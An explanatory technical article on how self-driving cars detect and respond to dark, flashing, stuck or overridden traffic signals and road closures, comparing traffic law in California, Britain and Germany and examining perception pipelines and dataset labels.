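# How self-driving cars handle broken, missing and overridden traffic signals and road closures

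## What counts as an abnormal state, and how a driving system reads the road

A self-driving car uses traffic signals, signs, painted lines, barriers and sometimes a police officer's raised hand to work out when it may move. An *abnormal infrastructure state* is a condition in which one of these is off, faulty, missing, moved, contradicted or overridden, so that its usual meaning no longer holds. Human drivers handle these conditions by relying on half-remembered rules, making eye contact and copying the car in front, but a car without a driver needs software to handle them.

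Suppose a driverless car is approaching a city intersection at night at 30 miles per hour, and the signals over every approach are dark. If the car is 60 metres from the stop line, it will reach the line in about four and a half seconds at that speed. Braking comfortably takes the last 30 metres, so the car has a little over two seconds to decide to stop.

In those two seconds the software has to establish that a signal exists, that its lamps are dark and not just hidden from view, and that it governs the car's own lane. It needs the rule for a dark signal, commonly an *all-way stop*, where every driver must stop and then take turns (many American sources say "four-way stop"). It also has to predict what other drivers will do, since a few will not stop, and detect anyone standing in the road directing traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's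 account of the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, says that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from staff. So the cars had the rule, but it seems they sometimes could not confirm with enough confidence that it applied.

### From sensors to steering

*TigAug* (2025), a paper on testing traffic-light detectors, divides a driving system into two main parts, perception and decision-making. Engineers often divide it further, into modules that each pass a result to the next.

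*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveys which sensors suit which parts of the road. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is good at detecting kerbs, road edges and other features defined by their shape. Cameras dominate for signals and signs, because these are small and their meaning depends on colour and fine detail. This makes dark signals awkward to handle, because lidar may help to confirm that a housing hangs over the road, but almost all the evidence on whether a lamp is lit comes from the camera.

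Perception software turns the raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and states, such as a signal head 40 metres ahead showing red. When it cannot determine what a signal shows, it should output an *unknown state*, which is different from detecting that the signal is dark.

Next the system compares this list with a stored map of lanes, stop lines and signal positions. The *map prior* is what that map leads the car to expect at a place before its sensors report. It helps at night, when an unlit black housing is easy to miss against the sky, because it gives the detector a place to look. The map also commonly supplies the *signal-to-lane association*, meaning which signal governs which lane or movement. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly recognise the visible signals and infer permission to move later, from the road layout, map priors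 or hand-written rules. A car can therefore read a lamp correctly and still be wrong about whether it may move.

Prediction software then forecasts what other road users will do, which a broken signal also makes harder. Watson (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Crashes Occurring at Intersections in Malfunction Flash*, cites an earlier researcher, Jenior, who observed several intersections where a faulty signal flashed yellow to one road and red to the other. More than half of the drivers facing the yellow stopped, although the law let them continue with caution. A forecast that they would continue would have been wrong about most of them. Planning software uses the forecast to choose a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

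Some driverless cars can also call on *remote assistance*, staff outside the vehicle who answer the car's questions or suggest an action without steering it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that when a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote team, an operator sends back the safest action, and the car typically follows that advice. This requires a working connection and an available operator.

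A driving system operates within an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it and in which it has permission to drive itself. Abnormal states don't all fall neatly on one side of that boundary. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on the safe states that a car falls back to when it cannot continue, lists poor markings and roadworks with special signalling among the failures within the domain, but incorrect marking or signalling among the cases where a car reaches or exceeds the domain's limits. A badly set up temporary signal fits both entries. Classifying such a signal as outside the domain doesn't solve much, since the car is already in front of it when the problem becomes apparent.

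An *end-to-end driver* replaces most of the chain with one learned model that goes from sensor data to a planned path with no hand-written steps in between. Its behavior at a dark signal comes from training rather than from a written rule such as "dark means all-way stop", and it may have learned shortcuts that work only while the lamps are lit. It also may have no intermediate output where an engineer can check whether it has recognized the signal as dark. Some researchers add explicit signal information back in. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) feeds detected traffic lights to end-to-end planners as an extra input. It reports that driving degrades gracefully when that input is corrupted with depth errors, deleted detections or invented ones. The tests don't cover a signal that is detected correctly but is dark. A *world model* is a learned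 model that predicts how a scene will develop. Developers use it for planning or to generate simulated driving.

### Seven things that can be wrong

The simplest abnormal state is a *dark signal*, an installed traffic signal that shows no light in any direction, usually because it has lost power. Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc, hazards across Austin* (2023) reported 118 of them at the peak of one winter storm. The City of Raleigh's *Traffic Signal Repair Team* explains that its signals switch to a backup battery and keep running for a period after the power fails, so a signal in a district that has lost power may still be working.

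Flashing signals are harder to classify, because the flashing may be intentional. Watson lists four causes. Agencies schedule flashing for quiet hours, which *Signal Flashing Mode Removed During Late-Night/Early-Morning Operation* (2009), from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes as standard practice for years. Technicians switch it on during maintenance. Police officers switch it on from a panel in the control cabinet before they direct traffic by hand. A conflict monitor, a unit that checks for signal errors and improper voltages, triggers it when it detects a fault. Yisroel R.'s *Spike in Traffic Signal Complaints Across NYC After Harsh Winter Weather* (2026) reports an example of this last cause in New York, where many signals flashed yellow because of voltage fluctuations after meltwater seeped into underground wiring.

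For the car, the colour of the flash usually matters more than its cause. The exception is a flash switched on from the police panel, because an officer may be standing in the intersection. A car facing flashing red cannot tell from that signal which colour the cross street has, because some agencies set failed signals to flash red in all directions and others give the main road yellow. *Malfunction Flash Mode Policies and Practice*, a survey of American agencies, found no general guidance that would make the choice uniform.

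A signal can also be fully lit and wrong. WHYY's *Cold snap zaps Philly traffic lights* describes crews trying to repair stuck signals in freezing weather, which is hard on the city's older electromechanical equipment. A stuck red looks normal in any single camera image and can be recognized only by how long it lasts. Contradictory signals are visible immediately. amNewYork reported that pedestrian signals at nine intersections along Central Park West showed "walk" and "don't walk" at the same time.

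Other devices work, but drivers cannot see them properly because a branch hides them, the wind has turned them or a car has knocked them down. Winnipeg's *2021 Traffic Signals Branch Annual Report* (Nagelberg, 2022) gives an average of about 370 damaged signals a year since 2011, with vehicle collisions as the most common cause.

Temporary control covers cones, barriers, construction signs and portable signals. Zhao and colleagues count these as road infrastructure only when they explicitly change the road's layout, the space open to vehicles or the rules. A row of cones across a lane counts, but a stack of cones on the back of a lorry does not, even though an object detector may label both "cone". Mishandling temporary control can lead to a recall. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported one in November 2026 over how the company's cars dealt with closed freeway lanes and with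 intersections under manual control.

Manual control is a separate type of abnormal state, in which a person overrides devices that may be working properly. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic to clear debris from a Bay Area freeway where no sign or lamp was faulty, and a driverless Waymo tried to get around the patrol cars. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed back with the traffic.

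Last, the map can be out of date. The City of Winnipeg converted three pedestrian crossings into vehicle intersections in 2019, according to its traffic signals report for 2023. A car that relied on a map surveyed in 2018 would have had the wrong information about all three, even though nothing on those streets was broken.

An intersection can also change from one of these states to another. In the San Francisco blackout, the signals went dark and police then began directing traffic by hand at some intersections, so a car that had correctly treated one as an all-way stop could have to follow an officer's directions a few minutes later.

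### Three faults behind one picture

If the map has a signal at an intersection but the camera image shows no lit lamp there, at least three different faults could be the cause, and the right way to drive depends on which one it is.

The infrastructure may have failed, as in a power outage. Drivers on every approach then see the same dead signal, and an all-way stop is the right response because the other drivers also have reason to stop.

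The car's perception may also have failed. The signal is working and shows red, but low sun, fog or dirt on the lens has hidden it from the camera. If the car now applies the all-way-stop rule, it stops, finds a gap and pulls out in front of drivers who have a green light and no reason to slow down. The car should instead distrust its reading, slow down, hold at the line, look for other evidence and ask for help if it finds none. Having several detectors vote is a weak safeguard because they can all agree on the wrong answer. In a road test at 25 miles per hour in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), every participating model failed to detect the target object. In another run, at 10 miles per hour, a partly blocked view led to a sudden loss of confidence in the detection.

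The map may also be wrong. For example, the city may have removed the signal last month and left the car's road with priority over the side street. The car should then follow the signs and markings now on the street and flag the map for correction. If it relies on the map instead, it will treat the intersection as an all-way stop and stop on a priority road, where the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The reverse error, a new signal missing from the map, is worse because the software may not look for it.

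A system that reports "dark" whenever it finds no lit lamp gives the same output for all three faults, and later stages can't tell them apart without new evidence. This is the practical reason to keep "unknown" separate from "dark".

### False go and false stop

Whatever the cause of the mistake, the car either enters when it should have waited (a *false go*) or waits when it should have gone (a *false stop*).

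*TigAug* describes a false go in which an Uber test car drove through a red light three seconds after it changed, while a pedestrian was in the crosswalk. When drivers misjudge whose turn it is to go, they can also cause right-angle collisions, in which one vehicle strikes the side of another. Watson found that these made up 73.8 percent of 65 crashes in Georgia in 2006 at signals in malfunction flash. The sample is small and the drivers were human, but a robotaxi that made the same mistake would collide at the same angle.

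False stops can also endanger other drivers, though they look harmless by comparison and a designer in doubt will be tempted to choose them every time. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes automated vehicles that stopped abruptly in a power outage and forced human drivers to swerve around them. It argues against this habit because such fallbacks limit the risk to the vehicle itself but don't account for how people drive around it.

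Many design choices reduce one kind of error but increase another. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness* includes a crude baseline that stops for any red light within 30 metres, whether or not the light governs the car's lane. This rule prevents some false goes but causes a false stop at every red arrow meant for the neighbouring lane. Asking a human for confirmation at a dark signal involves a similar trade-off, because the car stands still until an answer comes.

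### How often signals fail

Agencies publish counts, but they count different events. At the low end, Watson cites Jenior's survey of agencies in Georgia, which found a median of 0.05 reported outages per signal per month, or about 0.6 a year. ITS International's *Green light for traffic signal performance* (2016) reports an average of 413 faults a month across Greater Manchester's 2,400 signals, or about two per signal per year. Winnipeg logged 1,364 signal incidents through its public enquiry line in 2023, for 696 vehicle intersections and some 200 pedestrian crossings, or between 1.5 and 2 per installation. Its older records, which included only selected incidents, list 786 malfunctions for 2020. Some of the variation between cities surely comes from similar differences in what gets recorded.

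Winnipeg took 5.31 hours on average to close an incident. Multiplying this by the number of incidents suggests that less than one is open across the whole city at a typical moment, and that each signal is faulty for roughly a thousandth of the year. The estimate is rough because an incident can be trivial and a fault can begin before anyone reports it. A single driver would rarely meet a faulty signal, but a robotaxi fleet that crossed 100,000 signals a day (an illustrative number) would meet about a hundred faulty ones daily.

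Some days also bring many more signal faults than the average. Philadelphia's chief traffic engineer told WHYY that a normal winter day brings four or five complaints about malfunctioning signals. New York, which has about 13,500 signalized intersections, received 15,543 complaints in the first months of 2026, up 42 percent from the same period a year earlier, though several people may report the same signal. The city's transportation department took an average of two hours and four minutes to respond to urgent signal defects in fiscal 2025. In the Austin storm, about 40 percent of the city's signals lost power or communications. Faults that cluster like this affect many cars in the same hour, and if each car needs a person to confirm what it sees, the requests arrive together too. On the Saturday of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, by the company's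 own count.

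## Writing down the correct behaviour for each abnormal state

To test whether a car crossed a dark signal correctly, testers first need a definition of correct behaviour at that intersection. Traffic law provides most of that definition, but California, the United Kingdom and Germany each have different rules.

### Dark signals under three laws

California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* requires a driver who approaches inoperative signals to stop, and then lets the driver proceed with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. The exception is that a driver on a road that ends at the intersection yields to traffic on the road that continues.

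This amounts to an all-way stop, but a developer would soon find gaps in it. The text ranks vehicles by when they enter the intersection and doesn't include the familiar rule that whoever arrives first goes first. A Kansas city's ordinance, in Code Publishing's *Vehicles Approaching or Entering Intersections when the Official Traffic-Control Signal Is Inoperable*, instead has a rule for drivers who approach at about the same time. Section 21800 also doesn't cover two cars facing each other when one wants to turn left, so the developer has to find that rule elsewhere. It doesn't define "inoperative" either, so it's unclear whether a signal stuck on red qualifies.

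In Britain, drivers treat a junction with failed lights as unmarked and proceed "with great care", under rule 176 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*. The rule doesn't require them to stop. Nobody has priority at an unmarked junction, according to rule 146 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*. Software can't check for "great care", so the developer has to translate it into an approach speed and a minimum gap in the traffic.

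Germany's road traffic regulations have no separate clause for a dark signal at an intersection, but their existing rules on signals and priority cover it. In a 2024 copy from the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), section 37 gives light signals precedence over priority signs and priority rules. When the lights go out, drivers follow the priority signs, which German authorities commonly mount on or beside the signal poles. Where there are no priority signs, section 8 requires drivers to yield to traffic from the right.

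American intersections with signals usually have no such signs to fall back on. The national manual on traffic control devices bars stop and yield signs at signals except in listed cases, because conflicting commands could confuse drivers. CCM (2021), Connecticut's association of municipalities, quotes the manual in a bulletin on dark signals.

Some places have no clear rule for failed signals. In Hong Kong, CLIC's public legal information page *What should drivers and pedestrians do* explains that no law covers them and that the accepted practice is a four-way stop. The Transport Department instead advises drivers to slow down, or stop if necessary, and treat the junction as one without signals. A self-driving car that follows one version could conflict with a driver who follows the other.

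### One intersection, three outcomes

Suppose a main road crosses a side street and the signals are dark. A driverless car on the side street has stopped at its line. Another car is coming along the main road from the left at 50 km/h and is 50 metres away. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

If the developers trained the driverless car only in California, it will have learned that everyone stops at a dark signal. It predicts that the other car will brake, so it pulls out. At a gentle acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 3.9 seconds to cover the 15 metres across the intersection. If the other car keeps its speed, it arrives after 3.6 seconds, while the driverless car is still crossing.

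In California the main-road driver would break the law by not stopping. In Germany the same driver would probably have a priority sign and be right to continue, while the driverless car would have ignored its own give-way sign. In Britain neither driver has priority, so the driverless car has no rule on which to base a prediction that the other car will stop.

The error is harder to spot at German junctions without signs. There, a driver coming from the right has priority even if they arrive second, whereas in California the driver on the right goes first only when both arrive at the same time. A California-trained car that had stopped first would therefore pull out in front of a driver on its right who had priority.

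Conversely, a car trained in Germany may have learned that traffic on a main road keeps moving when the lights fail. In San Francisco, it would drive past a dark signal at full speed and could hit a driver who had stopped, looked and begun to pull out of a side street. Stopping at every dark signal in every country would prevent this crash but cause false stops on German priority roads.

### Flashing lights and missing signs

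Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21457*, a driver facing a flashing red light must stop and then follow the rules for a stop sign. The driver must stop at the limit line, before the crosswalk if there is no line, or, if there is neither, at the nearest point with a view of the crossing traffic. At a flashing yellow light, a driver may proceed only with caution.

Flashing yellow has other meanings elsewhere. In Germany it only warns of a hazard, so drivers still follow the priority signs. In Britain it is a normal phase at pelican crossings (signal-controlled pedestrian crossings), and drivers must give way to anyone still on the crossing. In New Zealand it means the lights are not working, and drivers use the give-way rules for an uncontrolled intersection, according to NZTA's *Intersections with traffic lights*.

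In British Columbia, the rule can change during a single outage. According to TranBC's *Traffic Signal Power Outage! What Do You Do?* (2016), signals there usually flash on backup power for up to eight hours and then go dark. While the side street faces flashing red, its drivers treat the intersection as a two-way stop, and main-road drivers can continue with caution. Once the batteries run out, the intersection becomes a four-way stop, so main-road drivers must stop too.

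A missing stop sign is a problem because drivers on the other road may not know it is gone. Suppose someone steals the stop sign from a German side street. A driver on that street sees an unsigned junction and expects to have priority over traffic from the left, but a driver coming from the left still has a priority sign, so both believe they may go first.

California's default rule, also in section 21800, requires a driver to yield to vehicles already in the intersection, and to the driver on the right if both arrive at the same time. It doesn't require anyone to stop. It also doesn't apply where stop signs face only some of the approaches, which arguably includes an all-way stop that has lost one of its four signs. In Britain, road markings may help when a sign is missing, since a stop sign comes with a solid white line across the road, and a broken white line requires drivers to give way.

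If the map shows a stop sign on a side street but the camera finds none, stopping is the better choice. The sign may have just been knocked down, in which case other drivers are relying on the car to stop. If the map is out of date, the car makes one unnecessary stop on a minor road.

### Which instruction wins

Several controls can apply at once, so a specification also needs an order of precedence. The German regulations set out most of this order. Police instructions override all other orders and rules, light signals override priority signs, and signs override the general rules of the road. Austrian law similarly puts both arm signals and light signals above signs and road markings, according to the text on JUSLINE, a legal database.

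The Highway Code is less explicit. Rule 105 requires drivers to obey police officers, traffic officers and traffic wardens, and rule 109 requires them to obey traffic lights, but neither rule ranks the two duties. The developer has to add the sensible reading that an officer waving traffic through a red light overrides the light. In California, section 21462 of the vehicle code requires drivers to obey a signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. Section 2801, in a 2005 edition of the California Code, also makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful direction from a firefighter who is wearing a badge or insignia and protecting crew and equipment. A detector trained only on police uniforms would miss a firefighter whom the car has to obey.

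Temporary controls are also binding. Rule 109 covers temporary signals and signs, and Shouse Law, a Californian law firm, interprets the state's duty to obey signs as covering those at work zones. Neither ranks a temporary device above a permanent one. Placing it higher is an engineering judgement, made because a crew put it there to change the usual arrangement.

The table lists controls from highest to lowest precedence and groups a signal's fault states below its working state. Entries in italics are engineering choices where the rules above give no clear answer.

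| State | California | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer directing traffic | Follow the officer, even against the signal | Obey the officer; *let this override the signal* | Follow the officer over every other rule |
| Temporary signal or sign | Obey it; *let it override the permanent one* | Obey it; *let it override the permanent one* | Obey it; *let it override the permanent one* |
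| Working signal | Obey it | Obey it | Obey it over any priority sign |
| Signal stuck on red | *Hold, then ask for help or reroute* | Hold; *ask for help or reroute* | Hold; *ask for help or reroute* |
| Flashing red | Stop, then proceed as at a stop sign | *Hold and ask for help* | *Hold and ask for help* |
| Flashing yellow | Proceed with caution | At a pelican crossing, give way to pedestrians on it | Follow priority signs; if none, yield to the right |
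| Dark signal | Stop, then go when safe; in a tie, left yields to right | Treat as an unmarked junction, with great care | Follow priority signs; if none, yield to the right |
| Sign present, no signal | Obey it | Obey it | Obey it over the general rules |
| Stop sign missing | Default yielding rule; *stop if the map shows a sign* | Follow the line on the road; *stop if the map shows a sign* | Yield to the right; *stop if the map shows a sign* |

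There is no satisfactory rule for a light stuck on red. In Britain, passing a red light is an offence even when the driver suspects that it is broken, and a junction with signals counts as unmarked only when they are unlit, according to Auto Express. A human driver may eventually creep through and risk a fine, but a company that programmed its cars to do so would be choosing in advance to commit the offence.

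The officer row also leaves out a lot of detail. In Germany, an arm stretched out across a driver's direction of travel means stop, and the order stands for as long as the officer keeps the same basic position, even with no further movement. Software that detects only waving would miss it. A raised arm means that drivers approaching the intersection must wait and those already inside must clear it, so the car needs to determine its own position before it can interpret the gesture. Drivers also keep their duty of care under the German rule, so if an officer waves the car forward while a cyclist is crossing its path, the car still has to wait.

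Legislators also revise these rules, so each entry needs a date as well as a place. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), the full text of the German regulations, lists an amendment from January 2026.

### What human drivers do

A car also has to predict whether other drivers will follow the rule, and there is little evidence on which to base that prediction. In *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems*, Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2009) analysed New York State's accident records from 2003 to 2007 for crashes related to dark signals. Right-angle collisions made up 77.7 percent of them, close to Watson's figure for flashing signals in Georgia, and rear-end collisions made up 11.2 percent. About 31 percent of the crashes had no reported injuries and 41 percent had one, which leaves roughly 28 percent with two or more.

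Wallace and colleagues also found that 47 percent of the dark-signal crashes happened at intersections with turn bays, compared with 29 percent of all crashes in the state. They conclude that these intersections are more dangerous when the power is out. I'd expect some of that difference anyway, since the statewide figure includes roads without signals, and turn bays are probably more common where there are signals. Crash records also don't include the number of vehicles that crossed dark signals safely, so we can't calculate the risk per crossing from them.

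For *Observation and Analysis of Driver Behavior at Intersections in Malfunction Flash Mode*, Truong (2008) filmed drivers in and around Atlanta and counted how often they failed to stop or went out of turn, relative to the number of opportunities to do so. Ten sets of counts come from signals flashing red in every direction, and 39 from signals flashing yellow to one road and red to the other. Drivers facing red had to guess whether the cross street also had to stop, based on how that street looked and how its drivers behaved. Truong found that this was difficult to guess where the side street carried a large share of the traffic. A driverless car should be less confident in its predictions of other drivers at such intersections, because those drivers are guessing who has to stop.

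Neither study measured what share of drivers stop at a fully dark signal. In one anecdote, from The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out*, a St. Paul resident was surprised by how many people drove straight through after a storm. Even a small share of drivers failing to stop would matter to a fleet. If, for illustration, that share were one in twenty and the fleet met one crossing driver at each of 7,000 dark signals, about 350 of those drivers would not stop.

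### When the law and local habit differ

One possible policy is to follow the law strictly and yield whenever there is doubt. The case for it is that wrongly proceeding is usually a worse mistake than yielding unnecessarily. Strict compliance is also easier to test, and a company can defend it to a regulator.

Its weakness is that the car may rarely get to go. Suppose crossing vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and none stop for the car. If the car needs a clear gap of T seconds, its average wait is (e^(λT) − 1 − λT)/λ seconds. With one vehicle every two seconds and a required gap of 8 seconds (again illustrative), the average wait is 99 seconds. Raising the gap to 12 seconds raises the wait to about 13 minutes.

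The alternative is to copy local drivers. Other people can predict a car that behaves as they do, and if drivers at an intersection let several cars through from each direction at a time, a car that insists on strict alternation will confuse them. In Hong Kong, where CLIC reports that no law covers the case, developers have little besides custom to guide them. But a car that copied the drivers in the St. Paul complaint would have run the dark signals.

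Copying people also means relying on informal signals, and traffic rules limit when drivers can do that. Under Rule 111 of the Highway Code, drivers should never assume that flashing headlights are an invitation to proceed. In Germany, a driver may rely on another giving up priority only if the two have reached an understanding, which is hard for a driverless car.

The better policy is to use the law to limit what the car does and local habit to predict what other drivers will do. In California, the car would always stop at a dark signal, even if many drivers ahead had not. It would then use observed behaviour to judge whether an approaching driver was really slowing down, and start to move once that driver had clearly yielded. German law offers a useful model for how the car should move. A driver who has to yield must show this in good time, particularly through moderate speed, and may edge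 forward carefully where the view is blocked. This approach works less well in Britain, because the rule for a dark signal sets few limits and leaves the developer to decide most of the car's behaviour.

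## Recognising that a signal is dark, flashing or faulty

A rule for dark signals helps only if the car can tell that a signal is dark. Recognising a dark signal is harder than reading a red or green lamp, because a camera can fail to find a lit lamp for many reasons besides a power failure.

### Locating and reading the lamps

*Traffic Light Perception* describes step by step how version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, recognises traffic lights. This is an early version and commercial systems have surely advanced since, but companies rarely publish theirs in this much detail.

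The car first looks up the signals ahead in its map. The map stores each signal as four 3D corner points, and the software projects these into the camera image using the car's position and the camera's calibration. The projected box can land well away from the real signal, so the software searches a larger region around it. A neural network draws boxes around any signals in that region, and the software picks out the expected ones by detection score, position and shape. If the network finds none, the output is "unknown" and the remaining steps don't run.

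In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) point out that this method works only on streets already annotated, and that few maps include the mounting heights needed for the projection.

A second network then gives each box four probabilities, for black, red, yellow and green. The software accepts the most probable state if its probability is high enough and otherwise outputs "black". If one box scored 95 percent for black and another scored 40 percent for red and 35 percent for yellow, for example, the software could output "black" for both, although only the first result is evidence of a dark signal.

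The last step corrects the reading over time. The software saves a definite reading such as red or green, and if it reads a later frame as black or unknown, it can output the saved colour instead. It also changes any yellow that follows red to red until green appears. These corrections make sense at a working signal, because a passing lorry may briefly hide the lamps and, in many countries, yellow doesn't normally follow red.

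The same corrections can cause errors when a signal fails. If the power fails while the signal is green, the software may keep reporting green for a while, which could make the car go when it should stop. If the signal is flashing red, the software can fill the dark gaps with the saved red and report a steady red, so the car keeps waiting when it should stop and then proceed. If a fault switches a signal from red to flashing yellow, the software reports red again.

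Apollo's output also cannot represent contradictory lights. If a fault lights the red and green lamps together, the software must report one colour or "black". ASAM's *Traffic lights*, part of a standard for describing simulated driving scenarios, avoids this by giving each bulb its own state. It also has a "non-functional" state for a signal showing a combination of lamps that makes no sense.

### Flashing and flicker

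A single image can't show whether an unlit lamp is dead or between flashes. *aUToLights* (2023) describes a multi-camera system that handles this with a detector and a tracker. The detector learned to label Michigan's flashing yellow arrow "yellow left" when it was lit and "off" when it wasn't. The tracker then had to combine the frames and report one continuously flashing arrow.

How long the tracker has to watch depends on the flash rate. The American national manual on traffic control devices requires 50 to 60 flashes a minute, with the lamp lit for between half and two-thirds of each cycle. The slowest cycle therefore lasts 1.2 seconds, with the lamp dark for at most 0.6 seconds. If the camera has a clear view and sees no lit lamp for two seconds, which allows for some missed frames, the signal isn't flashing at a legal rate. A faulty controller might not keep to the legal rate, and other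 countries set their own rates.

The software also has to check the signal often enough to detect flashing. Apollo 2.0 doesn't process every frame because computing power is limited and signals normally change slowly, but a flashing lamp changes quickly. If a system checked once a second, a lamp flashing once a second would be at the same point in its cycle each time and would appear either steadily lit or steadily dark.

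LED signals can look dark to a camera even when they are working normally, because many pulse on and off in time with the mains supply, too fast for people to notice. On a 60 Hz supply that commonly means 120 pulses a second, or one every 8.3 milliseconds. If the lamp is lit for half of each interval and the camera's exposure lasts one millisecond (illustrative numbers), about 38 percent of exposures would fall entirely within the dark half.

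A few more frames may not reveal the lamp, because a camera taking 30 frames a second takes one for every four pulses and so catches the lamp at nearly the same point in its pulse each time. If the mains ran slightly slow, at 59.98 Hz, that point would drift so gradually that the lamp could look dark for more than nine seconds, and a two-second rule would wrongly report a dark signal.

Exposing each frame for at least one full pulse avoids the problem, but it increases blur and risks overexposure in daylight. Varying the interval between frames also helps, because the exposures then fall at different points in the pulse. A second camera with different timing is another check.

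### How far ahead the car must look

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), a car covers about 36 metres while it watches a signal for two seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes another 53 metres, so the car has to start watching about 89 metres before the stop line. This fits with Apollo's requirement for a perception range above 100 metres. Polley and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector must respond within 100 milliseconds for safe braking, which would add less than two metres.

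An object's width in the image is its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With an illustrative focal length of 2,000 pixels, a signal lens 0.3 metres across spans about 7 pixels at 89 metres. Detectors often work with signals this small. Bosch reports a median signal width of 8.5 pixels in the test images of the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, a public set of labelled camera images. At this size, a lit lamp still stands out by its brightness and colour, but an unlit lens in a black housing is a dark patch that may be next to other dark patches.

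A longer lens makes the signal larger in the image but narrows the view. Apollo 2.0 uses a 25 mm telephoto camera and a 6 mm wide-angle one, and selects the longest lens that keeps all the relevant signals in view. If the two cameras have the same sensor, a lamp looks about four times as wide through the telephoto, but the signal can fall outside its view on a bend or close to the intersection.

Slowing down helps considerably because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same two-second delay and the same braking rate, a car travelling at 25 mph needs only 43 metres to stop, and the lens spans about 14 pixels at that distance. A car that finds no lit lamp where its map shows a signal can therefore slow down before it has identified the problem.

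### What the labels keep and what they lose

A detector can report a dark signal only if its output format has a state for one and its training images include examples. The table compares three public datasets and two open-source driving systems. Its details come from Waymo's *tf.Example Format*, Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)*, the Bosch and Apollo pages, and ROS's *TrafficLightElement*, which defines a message used by the Autoware driving system.

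| Dataset or software | Dark | Unknown | Hidden | Flashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | No label | Yes | No label | Red and yellow |
| Bosch | "Off", which includes lit lamps that flicker made look dark | No label | Separate from colour | No label |
| DriveU, from Ulm University | "Off" | Yes | Separate from colour | No label |
| Apollo 2.0 | "Black", which includes low confidence | When it finds no signal | No label | No label |
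| Autoware's ROS message | "Solid off" | Yes | No label | Yes |

Open Simulation Interface is a format for passing data between simulators and driving software. Its documentation page *Struct TrafficLight* distinguishes "unknown" from "off". It lists off, constant and flashing as separate modes and forbids "unknown" in ground-truth data, since a simulator always has the true state. Autoware's format also has a separate confidence field, so the software can report that a light is off with only 60 percent confidence.

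Some formats do not distinguish a signal that is off from one whose state is unknown. In the code of SMARTS, a driving simulator, "unknown" and "off" both have the value zero, so no later stage can tell them apart. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has an interface called *Traffic Light* whose states include solid and flashing versions of each colour and an unknown state, but no "off". A dark signal would presumably be reported as unknown, as would any signal that the camera had failed to read.

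Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7 percent of the dataset's signal states were missing or unknown. Most of these gaps occur because the car's cameras mainly capture the signals facing its own approach, rather than because of faults. If any of the signals were dark, they can't be identified from the labels.

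Yan and colleagues filled the gaps by inferring the colour of the light from how cars moved. A car that approaches the line at speed without slowing probably has a green light, and one that brakes to a halt probably has a red. The method also uses standard American signal timing to rule out conflicting greens. It reduced the estimated rate of red-light running in the data from 15.7 to 2.9 percent, which suggests many of the original labels were wrong.

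But the method assigns green, yellow or red to every signal, so the repaired data would contain no dark signals. Drivers at a dark signal stop and then move off in turn, which the method would probably label as a red light followed by a green one. A model trained on the repaired data would therefore learn from outages labelled as normal signal operation.

Automatic labelling can have a similar effect. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset for unusual driving situations, the software compares the colour of the bright pixels in each signal with set ranges. If it finds fewer than ten bright pixels, it uses all the pixels in the signal. A dark signal is likely to trigger that fallback, and the listed states don't include "dark", so the software could classify the signal by the colour of its housing, which is yellow in some American cities. The researchers use only the automatic red and green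 labels because yellow caused most of the errors, and this should remove some of these mistakes.

A format also needs to separate hidden signals from dark ones, since a hidden signal may be showing red. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes a format with separate modes for occluded, flashing and unknown signals. The benchmark in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* has only red, yellow, green and "none". The researchers use "none" when no dedicated signal controls a movement or when they can't reliably link a signal to it. They treat "none" as permission to go, so if a dark signal ended up in this category, a model trained on the benchmark would learn to drive through it.

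The widely used driving simulator CARLA also lacks a flashing state for traffic lights. Its source file *TrafficLightState.h* lists red, yellow, green and off, so a developer who wanted to test a flashing red would have to imitate it by switching between red and off.

A more complete scheme appeared in September 2026 in *CASCADE*, an NVIDIA dataset of 2,066 clips, each 20 seconds long (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026). Annotators labelled each signal head separately, marking it as fixed, flashing or off and recording when each state started and ended. They also linked drivers' actions to their causes, such as a stop to a red light. Each clip took experts between half an hour and two hours to annotate.

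Even careful labels can't show a stuck signal in a 20-second clip, because an ordinary red can easily last longer. The recordings in Waymo's dataset are also 20 seconds long, and Waymo's *Motion* says the company divides them into nine-second windows for prediction. To spot a stuck signal, a car would also need to know how long that signal's cycle normally lasts.

### Accuracy on rare states

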